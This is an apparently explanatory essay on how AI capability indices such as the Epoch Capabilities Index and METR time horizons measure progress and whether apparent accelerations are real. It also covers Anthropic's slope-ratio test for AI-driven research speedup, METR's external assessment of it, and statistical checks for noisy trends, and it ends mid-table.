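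Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive for several reasons. January 2024 was an arbitrary place to divide the benchmarks, some of the release dates came from web searches, and the average does not weight benchmarks by how often people use them. More seriously, the same pattern would appear if the new tests were in fact sharper and the index had corrected for this properly. Old tests may also look less sharp because testers mostly run recent models, which score near the maximum on them.

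### The join between METR's short and long tasks

METR gives nearly all its models the same tasks, so changes in an index's tests over time can't explain an acceleration on those tasks. Lewis therefore proposes a separate but related explanation for the time horizon. The SWAA tasks, which take seconds, make up roughly the easiest 25% of METR's suite, and most of the rest are the much longer HCAST tasks.

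A long task often requires many small steps to go right. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. At 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time. A five-point gain on single steps becomes a 25-point gain on the long task, so the longer HCAST tasks should separate models more sharply than the SWAA tasks. Steady progress would then produce slow measured gains while models were still learning the SWAA tasks, and faster gains once they moved on to HCAST.

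Lewis points out that the models' average score on METR's tasks also rises faster once it passes about 25%. If the ECI and the time horizon both combine easier tests with sharper, reasoning-heavy ones, their agreement about 2024 could come from a shared distortion, so it would not be independent confirmation.

But the best models passed the join too early for it to explain a break in 2024. In the METR data that Epoch AI published with its analysis, GPT-3.5 averaged 21%, while GPT-4 already averaged 36% in March 2023 and solved nearly all the SWAA tasks. The best average score then rose only to 40% by April 2024, before climbing to 75% by November 2025. The best models had therefore passed the join before both the slow year and the fast period that followed. METR also found that removing the SWAA tasks changes horizons by less than 10% in an analysis that starts with GPT-4, which is further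 evidence against Lewis's explanation of the 2024 break.

Another feature of METR's tasks fits the timing better and could explain some of the rise in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian found that half-hour tasks in the suite are barely harder for models than two-minute ones. Horizons can therefore rise quickly over that range with little real improvement, and the record horizon went from 9 minutes in November 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024. Growth should then have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, but the record doubled about every four months from October 2024 to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes.

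### WeirdML and the mathematics tests

WeirdML is a single benchmark, so new tests can't change its trend. Epoch AI found no acceleration on it, and one straight line predicted its results better than any of the other curves. Lewis sees this as support for the view that the tests changed, because WeirdML has low discrimination and doesn't combine old tests with newer, more discriminating ones.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML measures something developers haven't concentrated on. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. Both explanations predict a straight line, so this result can't be used to choose between them. The data also cover only about a year before the first reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

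The benchmark's creator has also converted its scores to time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that the horizon doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026 and that a single curve fits well. The individual values vary more than that fit suggests.

| Period | Rise in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2023 to June 2024) | 24 minutes to 1.9 hours | 5.3 months |
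| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview (June to September 2024) | 1.9 to 6.2 hours | 1.8 months |
| o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6 (September 2024 to February 2026) | 6.2 to 37.7 hours | 6.5 months |

The horizon more than tripled in three months when the first reasoning model came out, then grew a little more slowly than before. That looks like a jump without a lasting increase in the growth rate, but the estimate of growth before the jump is very uncertain. GPT-4's interval runs from 4 to 51 minutes, so the first doubling time could be from 2.5 to 10 months, even if the value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is exact. If it was 10 months, WeirdML would show a clear acceleration.

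The mathematics test OTIS Mock AIME shows a similar jump, from 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73% for o1. On the logistic curve that the ECI uses, capability rose 4.6 times as fast between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 as it had between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Between o1 and GPT-5, it rose 1.3 times as fast as in that earliest period. GPT-4's score of 1% and GPT-5's 91% are too close to the ends of the range to measure either of the slower rates well. But all four scores come from the same test, so a change of tests can't have caused the jump.

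The evidence for a jump around the first reasoning models is therefore stronger than the evidence that growth stayed faster afterwards. The ECI shows both. Between o1 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record score rose at nearly 13 points a year, well above the rate before the break. But the newest benchmarks affect measured growth most in this later period.

Epoch AI's mathematics index, which combines MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena results, also accelerated. Because the index contains only mathematics, a shift from general knowledge to mathematics can't explain its acceleration. Epoch AI also fitted the index to results on individual questions, giving each question its own difficulty and discrimination. This corrects for sharper tests more finely than the ECI does, since the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question.

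Lewis nevertheless sees a possible sign of distortion in the index. MATH Level 5 is the only one of Epoch AI's own mathematics benchmarks in it from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than that of the others. The trend also appears to bend less than the ECI's, so Lewis wonders whether a smaller change in discrimination produced a smaller bend, but admits that this may be wishful thinking. The change in discrimination is not smaller, however. The newer tests' discrimination is 1.4 to 1.7 times that of MATH Level 5, about the same as the ratio of 1.5 for the ECI's benchmarks, so the bend should have been similar too.

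Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is correct. That makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. On this point, Epoch AI and Lewis disagree less than it first appears. A real acceleration in mathematics and coding would make an index with many such tests rise faster than one that gave more weight to other skills. Both the models' faster progress and the choice of tests would then have contributed to the measured slope ratio.

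### Refitting the index with the same tests

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to keep the set of benchmarks fixed and see whether the break remains. The published checks come close to this but don't do it. Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times with random benchmarks left out, and reported the overall growth rate for each refit but not the slope ratio. They also compared the logistic curve with a cut-off straight line, but only on how well each fitted the scores. If the break disappeared with another reasonable curve, that would be strong evidence against a real acceleration.

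Lewis chose not to refit the index separately on older and newer benchmarks, because the data would become so sparse that even a real break might not show up. A more promising refit could use the few benchmarks from before April 2024 on which the best models still had room to improve that year, such as ARC-AGI (2019), MATH Level 5 (2021) and GPQA Diamond (November 2023). If the growth rate still nearly doubled, the new tests could not be the reason. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because models have since saturated GPQA Diamond, and a saturated test can make continuing progress look like a slowdown.

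## Can an index tell us what drives AI progress?

The ECI's equation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the index contains no information about why capability rises. To explain a rise, researchers have to combine the index with other data, and their answer can be very imprecise even when the growth rate is fairly precise.

### Better algorithms or more computing power?

Developers can improve a model by using more computing power (compute) to train it, or by finding better algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to measure algorithmic progress, which they define as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. They assumed that

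C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations in its training and log is the natural logarithm. k sets how much capability a model gains from extra compute. b stands for the quality of its algorithms, which raises capability at any amount of compute.

Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. A new model can then match an old one with less compute, F₂ instead of F₁:

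k log F₁ + b = k log F₂ + b + Δb

Rearranging this gives F₁/F₂ = exp(Δb/k), the factor by which the compute requirement falls in a year.

It is hard to estimate k because developers have increased compute and improved their algorithms at the same time, so a line fitted to all models would mix the two effects. Ho and colleagues therefore compared models within the same family, which share their algorithms and training data. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 capability units, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

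With k fixed, the equation gives b for every model with a known amount of training compute. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, because the larger model's compute isn't part of their F. Among the remaining frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The result is

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

so each year developers needed about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability.

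The answer changes a lot when k comes from one family instead of the average of all three.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Δb per year | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 times |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 times |

Lowering k from 0.168 to 0.12 raises the answer in two ways. With Δb unchanged, the answer would rise from 6 to 12. But a smaller k also means that less of the rise in capability is due to extra compute and more is due to algorithms, so Δb rises too and the answer reaches about 20.

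The intervals in the table reflect only the scatter of b over time, not any uncertainty in k. Across all three families, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times, where 1 means algorithms don't improve and 50 means a training run that needs $50 million of compute this year would need $1 million of it next year. They were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate, which is far above those of earlier research, but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date (the highest b) instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose from 6 to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

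The choice of anchors doesn't affect any of these figures, because stretching the whole scale changes Δb and k by the same factor. Stretching only part of the scale could change the figures, because k comes from LLaMA models, most of them weaker than the frontier models that determine Δb. The calculation is therefore reliable only if a capability unit means the same amount at both levels. If the scale made Δb 20% too large, a true sixfold saving would appear to be more than eightfold. The equation also assumes that k is the same for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

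The central estimate implies that better algorithms would add about 0.3 capability units a year if compute were held fixed, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Total growth was 0.55 units a year, so algorithms could account for anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine tenths of progress. The interval for total growth was narrower, at 0.45 to 0.67.

### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

The claim that AI is now speeding up AI research also depends on what causes growth. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for this speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version as two conditions: Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research, not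 from compute or other inputs. A capability index provides evidence on only the first condition.

Anthropic introduced its test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. It used an adapted version of Epoch AI's method on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores to the public ones, so the resulting Anthropic ECI (AECI) isn't comparable with the public ECI.

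Anthropic kept the highest score for each of its models and dropped models that didn't set a new company record. It then fitted a line with a breakpoint and calculated the slope ratio, as Epoch AI had done for 2024. But instead of searching for the best-fitting date, Anthropic placed the breakpoint in turn at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the slopes.

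| Breakpoint | Growth before (AECI points a year) | Growth after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The highest ratio deserves little weight. Mythos Preview is the only model after Opus 4.6 and came out about two months later, so the rate of 67 points a year comes from a single jump. The other two breakpoints also leave only a handful of models in the later segment, which again ends with Mythos Preview.

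Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The system card describes the slope ratio as relatively stable, but its conclusion says the size of the bend varied significantly with changes in data and method. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Anthropic's greatest concern was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have put the model higher or lower. Anthropic also said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

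Claude Opus 4.7, the public model that followed Mythos Preview, was much closer to the earlier trend. In a passage quoted under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was 1.0 AECI points above the line fitted to its frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line, or about five months ahead of it. One commenter concluded that Mythos hadn't accelerated research enough to improve the Opus models. However, Opus is a smaller model family than Mythos, so a one-off gain from size could explain the difference, and Opus 4.7 came too soon to show much about Mythos Preview's effect on later research.

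Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI hadn't caused a doubling. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the gains, who said they had made them without significant help from the weaker models of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that it could substantiate this evidence least in public, because the details were sensitive. It added that a rise ending with Mythos Preview could reflect help from earlier models but not from Mythos Preview itself. Several major contributions that early reports credited to Mythos Preview also turned out to be smaller than they first seemed, or to be reliable execution of a person's idea.

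Anthropic's remaining argument relied on a survey in which technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But researchers also need compute to test ideas, so Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity increase roughly ten times as large.

The fourfold figure is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it as equivalent to staff doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. If the true figure is lower, Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview is more secure, but surveys are less useful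 for detecting a real acceleration later.

### METR's assessment

By the summer, the estimates were close to the threshold. Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model didn't cross it. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low but still called a value above 2 plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is not meaningfully different from 2 given the size of the errors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic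 risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The review was part of a larger investigation, for which a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The comparison uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

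| Measure | Growth relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, but that range is METR's judgement after weighing all its evidence. The interval for the measured slope ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. The range from other methods may be more informative than either, because its lower end (1.1) would mean almost no acceleration.

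*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the later slope in METR's chart at about 29 AECI points a year. That is close to the 29.6 that Anthropic found in April with a breakpoint at Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. So the faster growth seems to have lasted, which Anthropic couldn't have known in April. But METR's result still comes from one company's sparse series, and from the same kind of two-line fit that often raises false alarms in simulations of steady progress.

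The 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the higher figure might also be inflated because Anthropic's models may have become overfitted to the benchmarks and because its progress in the baseline period was comparatively slow. Saturation adds to the uncertainty for Anthropic's newest models, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's 20 November capability update that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

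Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

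METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

### A late arrival or a single jump?

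In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up but doubts that AI research assistants are the reason. In the public ECI, the acceleration of 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, whose frontier began to rise about twice as fast when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's frontier showed a similar change only in late 2025. The blogger asks why Anthropic's later change isn't simply the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived later there.

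This explanation fits METR's warning about a slow baseline and Anthropic's statement in April that human research had produced the gains. It also fits the smaller ratio for all developers, since the rest of the industry had already sped up. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI agents, which were too weak in 2024 to help much.

METR's position is partly compatible with this. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its claim about AI concerns why growth was still fast a year later. But we can't tell why from the slope either. OpenAI's growth stayed faster after its own break, so a change in training methods could also have kept Anthropic's growth high for a year without help from AI. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, which rules out one alternative but not a change in training methods.

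Mythos Preview may instead have been a single large jump, with growth otherwise unchanged. If growth is normally 15 points a year, a 5.8-point jump would raise one year's gain to about 21 points, or 1.4 times the usual amount. The jump would account for about two fifths of the extra growth needed to reach 29 points. Mowshowitz considers the single-jump explanation defensible for public models alone, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Adding the latest of these unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

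dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a combination also fits well, with a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Under that description, growth is well above the old rate but short of a doubling. With so few models, the data can't separate a jump from a steeper slope very precisely, and the two have different implications for the future, because a jump adds its points once while a steeper slope keeps adding them.

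### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, some estimated the effect of AI to be as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had hardly thought about them. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

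Answering this question requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which no capability index provides. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, instead asks how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress.

Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to more than double in speed to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra estimates that it has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the amount of work, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times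 as much work. Cotra raises this to about 10 times to allow for new ideas becoming harder to find.

Ho and colleagues' algorithmic estimates show how uncertain the first step is. Suppose total growth doubles from 0.55 to 1.10 capability units a year while compute contributes as much as before. The table applies Cotra's square rule without the allowance for harder ideas.

| Growth from algorithms before (units a year) | Growth needed from algorithms | Necessary speed-up of algorithmic progress | Necessary increase in research work |
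|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 6.5 times | 42 times |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 4 times |

Anthropic's April estimate is about 40-fold (ten times the reported fourfold increase), and Cotra's is about 10-fold. The uncertainty about k is large enough to account for both estimates. How to interpret the staff polls also depends on k, since a true 12-fold increase would be more than enough for a doubling in the middle row and far too little in the top row.

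More objective measures of researchers' work also depend on assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Even in the bottom row of the table, doubling researchers' output would fall well short of doubling overall progress.

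Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold. The company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

METR's figures allow for a wide range of effects of AI on progress. If growth is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.72 times the old rate, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. If growth is instead between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate, with the same 80% share, AI adds between 0.24 and 1.6 times the old rate. METR also calls the 80% substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that the reasons for that figure are among the redactions.

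## How should a noisy or saturating trend be judged?

A growth rate can be reliable even if some of the scores behind it are unreliable. Researchers can test this by changing the data and assumptions one at a time and recalculating the rate after each change. An invented series of five frontier models, released a year apart, is short enough to test by hand.

| Year | Capability | Standard error |
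|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

The oldest model has by far the largest error, as in the real indices. A straight line fitted to the five scores with equal weights rises by 0.50 units a year.

### State the claim

Ranking models requires less precise data than measuring their growth rate, and detecting acceleration requires the most precise data. The newest model scores 2.1 units above the oldest, with an error of 0.61, so there is little doubt that it is more capable. The growth rate of 0.50 has an error of 0.12 if the models' errors are independent, which is precise enough to show that growth was fast but not to distinguish a rate of 0.45 from 0.55.

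Growth was 0.7 units in the first year and averaged 0.47 a year after that, but the first-year figure is too uncertain to establish a slowdown. It is the difference between two scores with errors of 0.6 and 0.2, so its own error is √(0.6² + 0.2²), or 0.63. If the oldest model's true capability was 0.6 higher than its score (0.8), first-year growth was only 0.1 and then rose more than fourfold. If it was 0.6 lower (−0.4), first-year growth was 1.3 and then fell by almost two thirds. The same shifts move the long-run rate only to 0.38 or 0.62, because it is based on five models over four years rather than two models one year apart.

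Growth rates measured over short intervals can be absurd. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction happened every month, the compute needed for similar performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Even precise scores are weak evidence of acceleration over short periods. In the invented series, growth measured with the three most precise scores was 0.4 units in the third year and 0.6 in the fourth. That increase of 0.2 is smaller than its error of 0.24, which is large because the middle model's score is used to calculate growth in both years.

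### Check the end points

The models at the ends of a series influence its slope most, so it helps to count how many scores each of them has and how many are in the middle of the range. Error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, so if the oldest model's error is six times the newest's, the oldest has a thirty-sixth of the information. If the newest has 18 useful scores, the oldest then has the equivalent of half a score.

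Saturation causes the same problem at the other end of the series. If the newest model had nearly maxed out its tests and also had an error of 0.6, the error in the long-run rate would rise from 0.12 to 0.17. The newest model would then need a harder test, and adding older models to the series would not be a substitute.

Published error estimates can also be too small. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that researchers should define capability before working out how to estimate it. They define a model's true accuracy on a question as its average accuracy over all natural wordings of that question, whereas a benchmark usually has just one. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks with many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, scores on the original wording differed systematically from the average, by up to 15 percentage points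 in either direction.

On a test with a discrimination (α) of 1, going from 50% to 65% adds about 0.6 capability units, as much as the oldest model's error in the example. The direction of the change varied between models, so some of this error should cancel for a model with many scores, but less of it will for an old model with three or four. Jo and Wilson's remedy is to run several wordings of each question and resample the questions, keeping each question's wordings together. This multiplies the number of test runs, and no one can do it for a model that its developer has withdrawn.

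When every model has an error estimate, the fit can weight each model by 1 divided by its squared error. Weighting gives a rate of 0.48 and reduces the rate's error from 0.12 to 0.06.

| Change to the example | Long-run rate | Growth in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Oldest model one error higher | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| Oldest model one error lower | 0.62 | 1.3 |
| Oldest model left out | 0.46 | – |
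| Models weighted by precision | 0.48 | 0.7 |

Weighting nearly removes the oldest model by giving it less than 1% of the total weight. It also moves the average date of the data from year 2 to year 2.8, so the rate describes a later period. If growth changed over time, the weighted and unweighted rates will differ even when the scores contain no error.

The error of 0.06 is probably too small as well. Some releases are larger steps than others, so frontier models don't fall exactly on a line. Allowing for 0.2 units of this scatter leaves the weighted rate at 0.48 but raises its error to 0.10. Weighting also can't correct an error that several models share, such as one from a misplaced old benchmark on which they were all tested.

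### Leave out influential data

Leaving out each model in turn gives rates from 0.46 to 0.52, so no single model determines the long-run trend. With thousands of scores, a few influential ones are harder to find, and leaving out data at random will usually miss them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tested popular platforms that rank models by which of two answers people or AI judges prefer. Removing as little as 0.003% of the judgements could change which model came first. That sensitivity depends on how close the leading models are, so a rate measured over several years should be much less sensitive to a few scores than first place is.

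Researchers need to leave out related benchmarks together, because random omissions like those of Ho and colleagues mostly keep the same mix of skills. Suppose that removing every mathematics benchmark lowered the scores of the two newest models in the example to 1.6 and 2.0. The rate would fall to 0.43, below the result of leaving out any single model, and researchers should then report separate rates for mathematics and for everything else. But removing a whole family of benchmarks also removes links between old and new models, which makes the fit noisier. That noise could itself change the rate, so the refit needs its own error range.

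Researchers can vary their assumptions about the starting date and the link function in the same way. Starting the example in year 0, 1 or 2 gives rates of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.50. Suppose another reasonable link function makes each unit above 1.7 worth only two thirds as much. The newest model's score then falls from 2.3 to 2.1, and the long-run rate falls from 0.50 to 0.46. The apparent speed-up in the last year disappears, because growth is now 0.4 in both of the last two years.

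### Keep the tests and the models the same

US educational testers learned this lesson before AI researchers did. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US pupils to track achievement over decades. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes results that suggested a substantial fall in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Education Week (1988) reported that the anomaly was blamed on changes in the test's design, and that the Education Department planned studies to validate how it ran the test. Beaton later gave the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure," which is quoted in the National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017).

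Keeping a test fixed also has a drawback. Andrew Ho, an education researcher at Harvard, describes the paradox that changing the measures weakens the basis for measuring progress, while keeping them weakens the basis for measuring what students currently learn. AI tests run into the second problem within a few years, as they saturate.

One of Andrew Ho's remedies is a bridge study, which gives the old and new versions of a test in the same period to measure the effect of the change. An AI index could do this by running both sets of tests on models that score in the middle of the range on each. NAEP also kept its older series alongside the new one. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, reading scores can be compared directly back to 1970–71 in the old series, while the main series starts in 1992. The two trends don't quite match where they overlap, so a researcher with only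 one of them would have missed some of the uncertainty.

The set of models matters as much as the set of tests. To compare their index with the ECI, Zhang and colleagues had to use only models with scores on both. Excluding the other models lowered their estimate of how fast an ageing model loses market share from 2.78 to 2.27 log points a year, or by 18%, while switching indices changed it by only 3%. Anyone comparing the full sample on one index with the smaller sample on the other would have attributed the difference to the index, when it came mostly from the sample.

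### Simulate steady progress

Before interpreting a bend in a trend, it helps to know how often noise alone would produce one. Suppose true capability in the example rises by exactly 0.50 units every year, and new scores are drawn at random using the errors in the first table. In about 35% of these simulated histories, growth after the first year appears at least twice as fast as in the first year, counting the cases where the second model appears weaker than the first. In about another 23%, it appears at most half as fast, so more than half of the histories show growth doubling or halving even though the true rate is constant.

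The real indices include more models but still have this problem, as the 38% false-alarm rate in Ho and colleagues' simulations showed. A simulation also includes only the errors its designer thought of, so one with independent noise would miss false alarms caused by an error that affects all the early scores.

### Forecast models the fit hasn't seen

A forecast checks a trend against data that couldn't have influenced it. A line through the first four models in the example rises by 0.49 a year and predicts 2.25 for the fifth, close to its actual score of 2.3. But the precision-weighted line through the same four models rises by 0.42 a year and predicts 2.12 ± 0.20. The actual score is compatible with both forecasts, so one successful prediction does little to determine the growth rate.

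Telling similar trends apart takes many forecasts of models released soon after the fit, such as those Epoch AI used to compare curves. Long forecasts are harder to check and much less precise. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend about three years to October 2028 and predicted a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Any result in that range would count as a success. A forecast checked on the same index can also succeed for the wrong reason, because a persistent bias in the benchmarks affects both the predicted and actual scores.

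### Compare with results outside the benchmarks

Checking an index against something other than benchmark scores can reveal a bias that its benchmarks share. In education, NAEP provides this check on the states' own exams. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a comparison of 26 states from 2003 to 2005 in which trends on state tests exceeded NAEP trends by 0.08 standard deviations on average. The difference could arise because the tests cover different skills, so it doesn't establish which trend is right. Reardon, Ho and Min model the disagreement and use it to estimate progress when either or both trends are available, rather than choosing one trend or averaging the two.

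Zhang and colleagues linked AI capability to what buyers choose. They measured capability on their own index and on the ECI, in standard deviations among the same 93 model versions. The frontier rose by 1.24 standard deviations a year on their index and 1.16 on the ECI, a difference of about 7%. The estimated response of buyers to one standard deviation of capability was 1.85 (standard error 0.48) on their index and 2.05 (standard error 0.40) on the ECI. Both indices therefore measure something that buyers value, but the market data are too noisy to show which growth rate is more accurate.

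Real-world results also depend on price, regulation and how quickly people change their habits. If they don't improve along with an index, the index may overstate progress, or people may not have put the new ability to use yet. The comparison is most useful when researchers say in advance which result should change, by how much and how soon.

### Report many analyses together

Each of these checks requires choices, and a researcher who tries twenty versions can publish the most striking one. Specification curve analysis, which psychologists developed for this problem, involves running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results; multiverse analysis is similar. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) draws on this literature, including work by Schweinsberg and colleagues (2021), who found "radical dispersion" in results when independent analysts tested the same hypothesis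 on the same data.

Three starting dates, two weightings and the two link functions give twelve analyses of the five-model series. The long-run rate ranges from 0.40 to 0.50, with a median of 0.46. Growth is faster in the last year than in the year before in all six analyses that use the original link function, and in none of the other six. Reporting this split is better than reporting that half the analyses show an acceleration, because it shows that the acceleration depends on the choice of link function.

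Ho and colleagues provide an example of this with real data, because they tried several methods of estimating algorithmic progress besides the one behind their central estimate.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Effect of compute estimated within model families | 6 times |
| The same, including distilled models | 5 times |
| Effect of compute estimated from all models together | 2.7 times |
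| One regression on compute and release date | 20 times |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | median 10 times (2 to 400) |

All five methods show that less compute is needed each year, but their estimates of how much less vary widely. These estimates don't deserve equal weight. The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low, because it attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, and the direct comparisons rest on only 6 to 12 models each. Taking the median would hide the flaws in each estimate. Adding more analyses doesn't help if they all use the same flawed scores.

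*Frontier Lag*, an audit that Gringras and Salahshoor first posted in May 2026, shows how checking a second index can separate a robust finding from a fragile one. It measures how far the models tested in academic papers trail the best models available at the time. The audit used an AI model to search 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Most of these papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the tested model's release date if that was later. They then tried five other assumptions about dates and repeated everything with two other measures: Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes, and the Artificial Analysis index.

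| | ECI | Chatbot Arena | Artificial Analysis |
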